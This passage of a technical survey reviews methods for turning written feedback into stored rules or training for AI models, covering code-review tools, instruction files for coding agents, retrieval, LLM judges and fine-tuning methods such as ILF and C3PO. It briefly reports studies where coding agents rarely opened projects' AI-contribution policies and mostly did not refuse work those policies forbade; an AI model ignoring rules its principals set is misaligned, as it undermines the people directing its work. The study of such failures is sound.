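Here d is the number of user preferences the benchmark checks, c is the number the update handles correctly, and n is the number of one-off details stored in the instructions. The factor v is 1 if the model correctly chose whether to change the instructions, and 0 otherwise. A model that stores anything after a comment with no reusable content therefore scores zero.

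The benchmark checks preferences about length, use of the first person, and one feature of style, such as exclamation marks. If an update handles all three correctly, keeping one stray detail lowers its score from 1 to 0.875, and keeping two lowers it to 0.8125. Missing one preference lowers the score to 0.75, which is lower than any number of stray details would bring it. This weighting may suit personal writing style, but it would not suit the data team. A stored "reports are for Q3" would spoil every later report, while a missed rule would only require the reviewer to repeat a comment.

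Training also scores the wording of each rule separately from the decision to keep it. If the model restates a request accurately but stores it when it shouldn't, it is rewarded for the wording and penalized for the decision. The same training run teaches the model to write its next response using the updated instructions.

Wang and colleagues tested three small models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on five kinds of writing, two of which (product reviews and abstracts) did not appear in training. SkillGrain's average scores beat the best competing method by 1.61, 1.13 and 1.32 points out of 100 for the three models. It beat an untrained model with no stored instructions by 10 to 12 points, but most of that gain came from practice in writing the responses. A version trained only in this skill, and not in updating instructions, gained 8 to 10 points.

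Splitting the feedback helped. Scores fell by 1.8 to 3.0 points when the model had to make a single keep-or-update decision for each whole comment. But a team can't get the same benefit just by copying the prompt. Without training, the same splitting and labeling procedure scored lower than using no stored instructions on two of the three models (69.4 against 70.4, and 70.9 against 73.1) and only 0.2 points higher on the third. A much larger model might follow the procedure well enough without training, but the study did not test one.

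All the feedback was simulated. Automatic checks compared each draft with the request and the user's earlier texts, and a small language model turned the differences into natural sentences. This gave the researchers a correct answer for every decision to keep or discard feedback, but it also made those decisions unusually clear-cut, because only feedback on style, not on specific content, was reusable.

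SkillGrain's prompt makes the same division, classifying requests to insert or remove particular names, facts or technical terms as non-transferable. By that definition, the model would probably discard "use the certified revenue view", the one part of the comment that the data team needs to keep. A team borrowing the method would have to write its own definition of what is transferable, with examples from its own work. Even with the clean division, about a fifth of the rules that the trained models marked as reusable on the two unfamiliar tasks were wrong.

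### Signals for making feedback permanent

Real comments don't come with correct labels, so existing tools use other evidence to infer which ones are worth keeping. Most of these tools review code by commenting on *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that colleagues check before merging them into the shared code. Asada and colleagues list the signals these tools use, and each signal misses different cases.

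| Signal | What it helps to establish | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers repeat the comment | It is more than a passing remark | Rare but serious faults may never recur |
| The comment generalizes | It can apply to later work | A vague rule generalizes easily |
| The developer acted on it | Somebody accepted the correction | Developers also fix one-off mistakes, and may ignore sound advice when they are busy |
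| A person or model judges it valuable | The reasons and the stakes | People need time, and a model may not know the team's standard |
| Developers react to the tool's own comments | Which comments are unhelpful | It gives no information about faults the tool missed |

Kleene uses a further test, which is whether a model already makes the reviewer's point without any rule.

The data team would need more than one signal to tell a standing rule about the data source from a one-off correction to the quarter. The query's author would fix both mistakes, so whether the author acts on a comment doesn't show which kind it is. Repetition usually does, but "this report is for Q3" will also recur if several analysts make the same mistake in one quarter.

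Bugbot, a code reviewer from Cursor, relies mainly on reactions. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao lists three sources: downvotes on Bugbot's comments, replies explaining what was wrong with them, and human reviewers' comments about problems Bugbot missed. The last two are written feedback, while downvotes are only ratings. Bugbot turns all three into candidate rules and keeps evaluating them on new pull requests. A candidate with enough support becomes active and begins to influence reviews. Bugbot can disable the rule if it then draws consistently negative reactions.

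A reviewer can also skip the waiting period. According to Cursor's *Bugbot* documentation, anyone who writes "@cursor remember" and a fact in a pull request creates a learned rule for future reviews. This suits the data team's reviewer, who already knows that the certified view is a standing rule and doesn't need to wait for repetition. Skipping the wait also removes the safeguard against storing a remark about Q3. Each rule has an optional field for the files it applies to. Leaving it blank is easiest, but the rule then applies to the whole repository.

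When Zhao wrote, more than 110,000 repositories had learning turned on, and Bugbot had generated more than 44,000 rules, fewer than one for every two repositories. Developers were resolving about 78% of the problems Bugbot reported, up from 52% at its launch in July 2025. However, Zhao attributes the improvement up to that point to offline experiments, so it is not evidence that learned rules work.

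Qodo's Rule Miner applies a stricter test before creating a rule. It searches up to about 1,000 of a repository's most recently merged pull requests for comments that name a specific problem and that the author acted on. It ignores praise, questions and nitpicks. Qodo's *Codify What Your Best Reviewers Already Know with Rule Miner* describes one repository where about 200 pull requests contained 97 suggested fixes. Authors accepted 11 of them, which became five rules.

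Acceptance doesn't always confirm a team standard rather than one reviewer's preference, although Qodo argues that it does. An author may also give in to a senior colleague or make a harmless change to get the code approved. Qodo's system may reinforce this effect because it gives more weight to reviewers who are responsible for the code. According to Qodo's documentation, a single comment from such a reviewer can become a rule. This exception is useful because the person who maintains the revenue view probably knows best when to use it, but it also means that some mined rules may be one expert's habits.

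Rule Miner also makes such mistakes easier to find by limiting each rule to the part of the code where similar comments cluster and linking it to the pull requests it came from. If developers keep dismissing a rule's suggestions, its influence declines.

Rule Miner generates at most ten rules per repository in its first run and at most five every two weeks after that. By default, Qodo activates these rules automatically for organizations that joined in September 2026 or later, and gives them to earlier customers as suggestions to approve. Teams can change this setting. Approving the rules by hand would take a few minutes every other week, because there are so few to read and the original discussion is one click away. The reviewer could also add the exception for cancelled orders, which nobody could find by counting accepted comments.

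## Supplying stored instructions when the model runs

A team has to put its stored instructions into the model's context. It can include all of them in every request or retrieve only those that seem relevant. If the data team has only its rule about the certified revenue view, it should include that rule every time. After a year of reviews, though, the team may have 200 rules. The model may overlook the relevant rule if it receives all 200, but retrieval may fail to select that rule.

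### Including every instruction

Giving the model every stored rule on every run is easy to implement and avoids the risk of omitting a relevant one. But each rule adds to the cost of every run, and the model follows the rules less reliably as their number grows.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews the tests of this effect. In IFScale, a 2025 test, models wrote a business report that had to include up to 500 specified words, each counting as one instruction. With 500 instructions, the best of 20 models followed only 68%.

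*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used a stricter measure, the share of answers that obey every rule. Five models wrote short essays under rules about length, paragraphs, and required or forbidden words, and a program checked each essay against every rule.

| Essays that obeyed every rule | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
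| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Each added rule makes a perfect answer less likely, even if the model handles every rule as carefully as before. If it follows each rule independently with probability p, it follows all n rules with probability pⁿ. At 95% per rule, that is under 2% for 80 rules, so the zeros in the table don't mean that the models ignored most of their instructions. But this arithmetic can't explain the whole decline. Sonnet followed all the rules in 93.8% of its essays when there were ten, which corresponds to about 99.4% per rule. At that rate it would have followed all 80 rules in about 60% of its essays, rather than in none.

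Part of the explanation is that instructions can conflict. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that the average conflict between pairs of instructions grew with the number of instructions. Some conflicts appear only among three or more instructions. For example, limits on the number of words, the number of sentences, and the words per sentence are easier to satisfy two at a time than all together.

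Every rule in Eliav's test applied to every essay, which is rarely true of a team's rules. Lines that don't apply may do less harm. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, placed one rule in instruction files of 25 to 500 lines, which a coding agent read at the start of each session. The rule required a marker comment at the start of every function. Neither file length nor the rule's position had a detectable effect on compliance. A single trivial rule is an easy case, but the two studies together suggest that the number of rules that apply to the same output matters more than the length of the text.

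A rule in the context can also affect answers that it shouldn't. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested whether remembered preferences lead models to leave out information that a user needs for a decision. For Gemini, one remembered preference raised the share of answers that did this from 16% to 64%. A long memory without that preference raised it to 40%, so extra text alone also made Gemini leave out needed information more often.

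*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for deciding when a preference applies, keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the situation. The data team could test its rules this way by requesting the same order totals once for a revenue report and once for an audit of cancelled orders.

### Retrieving the relevant instructions

A retrieval system usually converts each stored instruction into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a request arrives, the system converts it too, finds the instructions with the most similar embeddings, and adds them to the context. This keeps the context short however many instructions the team collects, but the search delays every request and can miss an instruction that applies to the request without resembling it.

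*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that mismatch causes a relevant fact to be missed. In one of its 125 tasks, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and much later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither message mentions almonds. When such facts were in its context, the model took them into account 84.0% of the time. Six memory systems that had to retrieve the facts scored at most 14.4%, although some recalled nearly all the facts when asked directly. A much larger embedding barely narrowed the gap. Keeping a simple user profile in the context raised the score to 68.8%.

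Li and colleagues deliberately made these tasks hard for retrieval by starting with 1,000 candidates and discarding the 700 in which the fact and the request looked alike. Most of a team's rules would be easier to find. For example, the request "show revenue by region" shares a word with the rule about the revenue view. But "which customers deserve a discount?" may also need revenue figures, and a search might not connect it to that rule. The team should therefore always include any rule whose omission could cause a serious mistake.

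An agent that searches for rules itself can fail even earlier, by never opening them. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on open-source projects with policies about AI-written code. When the agents had to find the policy file themselves, they opened it in only 12 of 347 runs. Quoting the rule to them improved compliance with some policies. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its use of AI in 77% of runs with the quotation and 37% without it. But when the policy required agents to refuse the work, three of the four never refused, even when the rule was quoted to them.

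Databricks' *Memory scaling for AI agents* describes the same difficulty, that an agent has to decide what to look for before it knows what the store contains. The company's agents also reused wrong results from earlier work, with more confidence the second time. An agent that learned last quarter's table names might keep querying tables that no longer exist.

Retrieval can still work well when past cases resemble new ones. Databricks tested an agent that answers business questions by writing SQL. As labeled examples accumulated in its memory, its score on unseen questions rose from near zero to 70%, about 5% above a version that used instructions and examples written by experts. The agent also needed only about 5 steps per question instead of 20. The examples contained correct answers rather than reviewers' reasons, so the result is better evidence for retrieving past cases than for written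 feedback.

### Agent Learning from Human Feedback

In August 2025, Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* applied retrieval to experts' comments. Its system, Knowledge Assistant, answers questions from a company's documents. In the main example, the company hosts databases, and a user asks how to extract part of a date. The assistant suggests the function weekofyear(), which works in several versions of SQL but not in PostgreSQL, the version the company's users prefer. An expert comments that "the answer should be compatible with PostgreSQL".

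The assistant then has to decide which later questions the comment applies to, which Databricks calls scoping. The comment should affect the answer to a question about the difference between two dates in SQL, but not a choice between two charting libraries. The assistant keeps every comment and retrieves those that seem relevant to each new question. The expert doesn't have to write down when each comment applies, but nobody can check those conditions in advance, as the data team could with a rule that begins "for any query that reports revenue".

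The comment also has to reach the components that need it. Knowledge Assistant writes a search query, retrieves documents, and composes an answer from them. When somebody asks about the difference between two dates, it adapts the search query to PostgreSQL before writing a PostgreSQL answer. If only the component that writes the answer received the comment, it might have to work from documents about other databases. Similarly, the component that chooses the tables needs the data team's rule before another component writes the query.

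Databricks tested the assistant on questions about the company's documentation. One LLM judge scored *answer completeness*, or how well an answer matched a reference answer. Another scored *feedback adherence*, or how well it met expert expectations. An answer with weekofyear() could score well on completeness but fail on adherence. With up to 32 comments, adherence on unseen questions rose from 11.7% to nearly 80%, and completeness rose by 12 percentage points.

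The increase in adherence is large, but it was easier to achieve in the test than it would be in practice. The researchers wrote the comments from the same predefined expectations the judge used for grading, so each comment gave the assistant part of the grading criteria in clear language. Real reviewers forget exceptions, contradict each other, and write vague comments such as "wrong again".

LLM judges may also overestimate how often models follow instructions. In one study that Kutomanov reviews, models had to follow ten instructions at once. A judge model counted 65.7% of the answers as following all ten, while a program counted only 21.3%.

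The competing systems received no feedback, so they couldn't learn what the experts expected. A fairer test would have put all 32 comments into a competitor's prompt, where they would easily have fit, to show whether retrieving comments works better than including them all. The study shows that an assistant can apply clear comments to new questions, but it does not show that comments work better than ratings, because no version of the assistant learned from ratings.

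### General guidelines and past cases

Databricks' *MemAlign* combines full inclusion with retrieval to make LLM judges grade more like experts. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the data team's problem, an assistant calculates revenue from raw tables. The judge approves the query because it runs efficiently and joins the tables correctly, but the expert rejects it, partly because it doesn't use the certified view.

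MemAlign uses a model to extract general guidelines from the expert's feedback, such as "Always prefer certified views over raw tables", and saves individual cases, particularly those the judge got wrong. When the judge grades a new output, its context contains the original rubric, all the guidelines, and the most similar past cases (five in the main experiments). The judge's weights don't change, and users can delete outdated records.

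MemAlign learned from up to 50 examples in about 40 seconds, at an average cost of $0.03. Automatic prompt optimizers, which improve a prompt by testing versions of it against labeled examples, cost $1 to $5 and took 9 to 85 minutes. On unseen examples, MemAlign was better than the optimizers at judging whether answers were correct and about equal on the other criteria, so its main advantages are price and speed. Written feedback had a slight early advantage over labels alone. Searching the past cases adds 0.8 to 1 second to each judgment, or more than two hours over 10,000 judgments made one after another.

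Nosov, Martinović and colleagues tested the method on a harder task in *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*. Genie Code, an AI agent from Databricks, had written 50 notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. Experts scored each notebook from 1 to 3 on up to nine aspects and briefly justified their scores. The judges learned from three quarters of the notebooks and graded the rest, in rotation. The table shows the average distance between the judge's score and the expert's.

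| Aspect of the notebook | Original judge | With guidelines and past cases | With guidelines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 0.680 | 0.180 | 0.260 |
| Using the trained model | 0.562 | 0.125 | No significant improvement |
| Filling in missing data (imputation) | 0.474 | 0.053 | No improvement |
| Recording experiments (MLflow logging) | 0.062 | No significant change | 0.396 |

With both kinds of memory, the judges improved significantly on the first three aspects in the table but not on the other six. Their error rose slightly on data exploration, where the experts disagreed with each other most. The researchers appear to have estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 100 notebooks from the 50, which would make their margins of error about 30% too narrow. This matters little for the largest changes but makes the borderline ones less certain.

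Removing the past cases made the judge worse on almost every aspect, which surprised Nosov and colleagues. They had suspected that 50 notebooks were too few to provide close matches, and that loosely related cases would confuse the judge. The gain on missing data disappeared, and the judge for experiment recording went from almost perfect to unreliable. Its error rose from the equivalent of three one-point mistakes in 48 notebooks to the equivalent of 19.

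A likely reason is that guidelines leave out how much each fault matters. An expert might remark that a notebook should have recorded more settings and still give it a 3. If that remark becomes a guideline, the judge may deduct a point from every notebook that records too few settings. A past case includes the score, which shows that the expert tolerated the fault. The risk is greatest where the judge already agrees with the experts, because most of the scores a new guideline could change are already correct.

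Guidelines can also leave out exceptions. For example, "Always prefer certified views over raw tables" makes no exception for counting cancelled orders. The data team could add one, or save a case in which the reviewer accepted a count of cancelled orders from a raw table. Doing both would be sensible, since the saved case only helps if the system retrieves it.

An independent study also found that combining guidance with cases helps. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write critiques of labeled examples, store the critiques, and condense them into general guidance. Using both the critiques and the guidance raised accuracy by an average of 8.1 percentage points over no memory, and by 4.6 points over retrieving examples with labels only. The gains varied widely between models and subjects, so a team should test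 the method on the model it uses.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Coding agents mostly rely on something simpler, a text file of instructions stored with the project's code. Many tools share the AGENTS.md format, and Anthropic's Claude Code uses an equivalent called CLAUDE.md. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found that none searched code with embeddings. The agents used ordinary text search, analysis of the code's structure, and instruction files that they located automatically.

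Tools differ in how they combine several instruction files. According to McMillan, Claude Code reads the CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder at the start of a session, but reads one in a subfolder only when its work reaches that folder. By default it doesn't read AGENTS.md, but a line in CLAUDE.md can import that file. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex assembles its instructions in layers, including the project's AGENTS.md.

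Files in subfolders are a form of retrieval by location. If the data team keeps its revenue reports in one folder, it can put the rule about the certified view there, and the agent won't load the rule for unrelated work. But an agent that writes a revenue query in another folder won't load the rule.

Headings inside a file can also limit a rule's scope. In an example from *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026), the line "Use pytest" appears under "Testing", which is under "Backend". A system that extracts the line without its headings might apply it to the whole project. ContextCov, Sharma's tool for enforcing such rules, therefore rewrites each rule to include the scope its headings imply.

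When two files conflict, both instructions end up in the same context, and loading them doesn't guarantee that the model will follow either one. McMillan tested this by putting the marker-comment rule in CLAUDE.md and a ban on such comments inside functions in AGENTS.md. The ban had no detectable effect on how often the agent added the marker. McMillan tested only one pair of instructions, but also cites research showing that models don't reliably follow a formal order of priority. The data team should therefore write its exception for cancelled orders into the older rule, "Never query raw tables", rather than expect an instruction in a more specific file to override it.

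### How often agents follow the files

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared instruction files from real projects with the code changes that agents later made. They generated small programs to check individual instructions, and could check 2,053 instructions this way. On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant changes, but few instructions were near that average. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%.

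The split is partly due to small samples. Half the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes, and a quarter had only one, so their score could only be 0% or 100%. Only 71.3% of the checks that the researchers inspected implemented the instruction correctly. The study also had no runs without the files, so some of the instructions that agents "followed" may have matched what they would have done anyway.

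How a team words an instruction can affect whether an agent follows it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) wrote four versions of a rule requiring marker comments and added each to the instruction files for 86 programming tasks. A session counted as compliant only if the agent marked every function it added or changed.

| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
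|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: mark every function you add or modify | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Conditional: if you add or modify a function, mark it | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Prohibition: never add or modify a function without the mark | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

A fourth model stayed below 1.5% with every wording. For the other three, the conditional wording did worse than both direct wordings. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an "if" makes the agent judge whether the condition holds before it acts, which makes the rule easier to overlook. They tested one sentence of each type, so other sentences might give different results.

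A rule with a limited scope always has a condition, but it can still be worded directly. All four versions applied only to functions that the agent added or modified, and the direct version expressed that condition by naming what the rule applied to. The data team can do the same by writing "Use the certified view in every revenue query" instead of "If a query reports revenue, use the certified view". It shouldn't remove the condition to make the rule sound firmer.

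Giving a reason for a rule made no difference to compliance for Opus, reduced it for Sonnet, and raised it for gpt-oss-120b. A team that uses several models may therefore find that no single wording suits them all. The reason still helps the people who maintain the rule, so if including it makes a model less reliable, the team could keep it in its records instead.

Compliance can also fall during a long session. In McMillan's experiments, the odds that an agent added the marker fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote, though the decline was uneven and much of it came within the first few functions. Repeating the rules may help. Kutomanov's review includes a test with conversations of up to 20 turns, in which repeating all the requirements at the end raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points.

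### Why following conventions may not solve more tasks

Developers often write instruction files hoping that agents will solve more tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such files. A solution counted as successful if it passed automated tests. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, which could easily be chance. Model-generated files lowered it by 2%, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 23%.

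The agents hadn't ignored the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when no file did. With instruction files, they also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting instruction files to what an agent can't learn from the project's other documents, such as unusual conventions.

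*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared including the whole AGENTS.md file in every turn with letting the agent open topic files as needed. Claude Code solved 55.6% of its tasks with either method and 53.3% without instructions. Codex solved 56.9% with the whole file, 52.9% with topic files and 58.8% without instructions. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study would have missed a true difference of 30 percentage points almost half the time, so it can't establish that the methods work equally well. A plausible reason for the small differences is that, in the near misses Khatri examined, the agents had made engineering mistakes that no fact about the project would have prevented.

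The instructions did change how Claude worked on one project, where the file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the file included in every turn, and 1.67 times when it could read the file on demand. These averages come from only a few tasks, but they suggest that an agent can follow a useful instruction without solving more problems.

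Instruction files can reduce running time and the number of output tokens. Lulla and colleagues ran Codex on 124 small code changes. With an AGENTS.md file, the median running time was 28.64% lower and the median number of output tokens 16.58% lower. They selected files that described the project's structure and conventions, which may have saved Codex some exploration. They didn't measure whether the code was correct or matched what the developers wanted.

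Task success and conformity differ because several solutions to a task can work while the team accepts only one of them. For example, a query on the raw orders table runs without errors and returns a believable revenue figure. A test that checks only the columns and date range would accept both this query and the one on the certified view, so the rule about using the view would appear useless even if the agent always followed it. If the test included more of the team's standard by comparing the total with the official figure, the raw query would fail, and following the rule would count as solving the task.

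Gloaguen and colleagues therefore provide good evidence against expecting an instruction file to make an agent a better programmer, but little evidence about whether it makes the agent follow a team's standards more closely. A team needs to measure both whether the code works and whether it follows the instructions. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) measured both and found that the share of answers that passed all the tests and followed all the instructions dropped significantly as instructions were added.

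Compliance can also improve without a matching change in task success. Sharma's tool turns written rules into programs that check an agent's commands and code while it works, so that the agent can correct violations. On 300 programming tasks, compliance rose from 67.0% with written instructions alone to 88.3% with the checks, while task success held steady. The data team's rule can be checked this way because a program can read the table names in a query. It is harder to decide whether the query reports revenue, and the team may still need a model or a person to do so.

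## Training a model on written feedback

Instructions in the context can tell a model what a team wants but can't give it a skill it lacks. Song and colleagues tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. It solved 5.8% of them before training. With Feedback Descent, which uses comments to improve text without changing the model's weights, it solved 5.5%. Training on comments raised that to at least 80%. Training mattered much less for story writing, where Feedback Descent raised the score from 4.20 to 8.25 out of 10 and the best training method reached 8.80.

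Training therefore makes most sense for skills, and for habits that nearly every output needs and the team expects to keep. The data team's rule about the certified revenue view should stay in the context, because the view may change and a rule is hard to remove from the weights. But if the model keeps joining tables in ways that count the same order twice, training on many corrected queries might help, provided the team can change the model's weights. The instruction "Don't count orders twice" is hard to follow because the mistake looks different in every query.

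### Imitation learning from language feedback

The earliest of these methods turns each comment into a corrected example. After the 2022 trial with 100 comments, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, expanded it to 5,000 and named it imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). It has four steps:

1. The model writes an output, and a person comments on it.
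2. A language model uses the comment to write several revisions.
3. A model or an automatic test picks the best revision.
4. The developers fine-tune the original model to produce that revision from the request alone, without the comment or the first draft.

If the data team used ILF, the reviewer's comment would guide the revision, but the team would fine-tune the model only on requests paired with corrected queries. The reason for a correction would affect the model's weights only through those examples.

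Scheurer and colleagues justify the recipe with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p\* ‖ π) = Σ p\*(x) log[ p\*(x) / π(x) ]

π(x) is the probability that the model in training gives to output x. p\* describes an ideal model, whose probability for each output is proportional to e^(βR(x)), where R(x) is the output's quality. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. Training can change π but not p\*, so minimizing the divergence amounts to making π give high probability to outputs drawn from p\*. That is ordinary fine-tuning on good examples.

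ILF samples revisions because nobody can sample from the ideal model. Each revision should count in proportion to p\*(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the chance that the revision process produces it. Since q(x) is also unknown, Scheurer and colleagues assume it is the same for every revision, on the grounds that human feedback is good. The weight then depends only on e^(βR(x)). A revision with a quality of 0.9 counts 2.7 times as much as one with 0.8 at β = 10, and about 22,000 times as much at β = 100. As β grows without limit, only the best revision counts, which gives step 3. The derivation explains what ILF aims for, but it doesn't protect against bad comments. If a comment leads every revision into the same mistake, the model learns that mistake during fine-tuning.

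#### Results on summaries

The larger test used posts from Reddit. For each post, an annotator chose between two summaries, commented on the most important fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. Collecting this data and evaluating the results cost $40,000. Scheurer and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 and asked people to compare its summaries with the human-written ones. People preferred the ILF model's summary 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on the human-written summaries and 27.3% for one fine-tuned on the uncorrected drafts. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so ILF's lead over the model trained on human-written summaries could be due to chance.

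Comments accounted for only part of the improvement in the revisions. When a model revised its drafts without a comment, evaluators preferred the revision to the draft 59.4% of the time. This rose to 63.9% with a comment, and to 69.1% when the model picked the best of five revisions. The chosen revisions fixed the most important fault 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for revisions written without the comment. The model was also weak at choosing among revisions. Its picks beat randomly chosen revisions 56% of the time, while picking the longest revision did so 65% of the time.

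In the 2022 trial, the researchers wrote the comments themselves and often said what the summary should include. ILF beat an existing instruction-following model with 100 of those comments, but not with 100 comments from hired annotators. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the comments' style explains much of the difference in results.

They also compared ILF with a reward model trained on the annotators' preferences, which picked the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-following model. This method beat ILF at every amount of training data. But it used 64 summaries for each post, while the ILF model wrote only one, so the test doesn't show which kind of feedback was more informative. Combining the two methods worked best. When the reward model picked from 64 summaries by the ILF model, people preferred its choice to the human-written summary 50.8% of the time. That figure comes from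 a separate evaluation, but it suggests that comments and preferences provided partly different information.

#### Results on code

In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) applied ILF to short Python problems, where automatic tests could identify correct revisions. They used the 6.1-billion-parameter model CodeGen-Mono and collected comments on problems it had failed in all 30 attempts. The model was poor at using comments, so they first trained a separate copy to revise programs, using 44 comments with human-written corrections. This copy fixed 78 more programs, which they used to train the final model.

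| Training data | Problems solved on the first try |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% |
| Revisions based on a model's comments (best version) | 25% |
| Corrections written by people | 33% |
| ILF revisions based on people's comments | 36% |

The untrained model is a better baseline than the 22% in the rise from 22% to 36% that Chen and colleagues emphasize, because the 22% comes after training on the benchmark's solutions, which made the model worse. The gain over the untrained model is ten percentage points, which is a lot from 122 comments. This is probably because the revisions were close to the code the model already wrote, so it had less to relearn than from someone else's solutions. The benchmark's solutions were also less predictable to the CodeGen model, on average, than the revisions.

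Each annotation included a corrected program and took 27 minutes and cost $23 on average. The revising model produced fewer correct programs when comments covered more bugs, so a team could give it one bug at a time, even if reviewers comment on several. The advantage of human comments over a model's is probably out of date, since the commenting model was GPT-3.5 and Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow.

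The data team could select revisions this way only if its tests compared each total with the official revenue figure. Otherwise, the team would train the model on revisions that run but don't meet its standard.

### Limiting where a lesson applies

ILF has no mechanism for keeping a lesson within its scope. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, addressed this with C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization). It starts from one sentence of feedback, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", and creates its own training data. GPT-4 writes requests to which the feedback applies, along with near misses that look related but shouldn't change the answer. A third set, of unrelated requests, comes from an existing collection. For the data team's rule, the three kinds could look like this:

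| Kind of request | Examples | What training should do |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | "Show revenue by region for Q4." "Which product earned the most last month?" | Favor the query on the certified view over the model's original query |
| Near miss | "How many orders did customers cancel in May?" "Who maintains the revenue view?" | Keep the original answer |
| Unrelated | "List customers with no phone number." "Explain what a left join does." | Keep the original answer |

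The current model answers every request. For in-scope requests, it also revises its answer to follow the feedback, and C3PO treats the revision as the winner of a pairwise preference without asking a person. The training loss has three parts:

loss = DPO loss on in-scope pairs + λ₁ × supervised loss on unrelated requests + λ₂ × supervised loss on near misses

The first part, from direct preference optimization (DPO), favors the revisions. The supervised loss is −log p(y), where y is the original model's answer and p(y) is the probability the model now gives it. This loss rises when training makes y less likely, and the factors λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily it is weighted.

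Because the revision is always the winner, Stephan and colleagues could work out the ideal result of the DPO part. At β = 1, it is a model that answers immediately as the original model would after revising. A lower β exaggerates the difference between the original model's first answers and its revised ones. At β = 0.5, an answer that revision makes twice as likely becomes four times as likely, before rescaling.

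Stephan and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B with 100 pieces of feedback. They wrote half, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. The scores below compare each new answer with the original. The middle column measures any change in how closely answers followed the feedback on near misses and unrelated requests, so lower is better.

| Method | Following the feedback in scope | Change out of scope | Overall |
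|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| The same, but first reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Distillation on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Distillation, holding other answers fixed | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

Stephan and colleagues report that C3PO reduced overgeneralization by 30%. Their table shows a larger drop, from 0.503 with prompting to 0.150 with C3PO, which is 35 points on a 100-point scale, or a relative drop of 70%. But prompting followed the feedback better in cases where the feedback applied. Which method is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and the overall score weights the two equally.

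The comparison with DPO alone is the clearest evidence that the extra losses help, because both methods used the same in-scope pairs. Adding near misses and unrelated requests improved both scores. A stricter constraint, which made the model match all of the original model's probabilities out of scope and not just its sampled answers, made it follow the feedback less well in scope.

The result for prompting is probably dated. Mistral 7B was a small model even in 2024, and a current model should be better at applying instructions only where they are relevant. GPT-4 also wrote much of the training data and judged most of the answers, so any mistake it made about a rule's scope could have affected both.

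For the data team, the main difficulty would be the near misses. GPT-4 has no information showing that cancelled orders need the raw table, and might have put that request in scope. The reviewer should check the generated requests before training, which is easier than checking the trained model afterwards. The supervised losses also preserve the model's earlier behavior, so if it already counted cancelled orders incorrectly, C3PO would train it to keep doing so.

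A team with many rules would also need to combine them. Stephan and colleagues trained a small, separate set of extra weights for each rule, then added two sets together. In ten such pairs, the model followed both rules about as well as it had followed each one alone. They didn't test larger combinations.

### Using the comment as part of the request

ILF and C3PO discard bad answers or use them only as the losing answers in comparisons. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on good and bad answers alike. The model receives a comment and a request, and learns to produce the answer that drew that comment. The paper calls the result a *feedback-conditional policy*. Users can then put a favorable comment, such as "correct, efficient and compact", in front of a new request to get the kind of answer that would earn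 it.

The mathematics is Bayes' rule:

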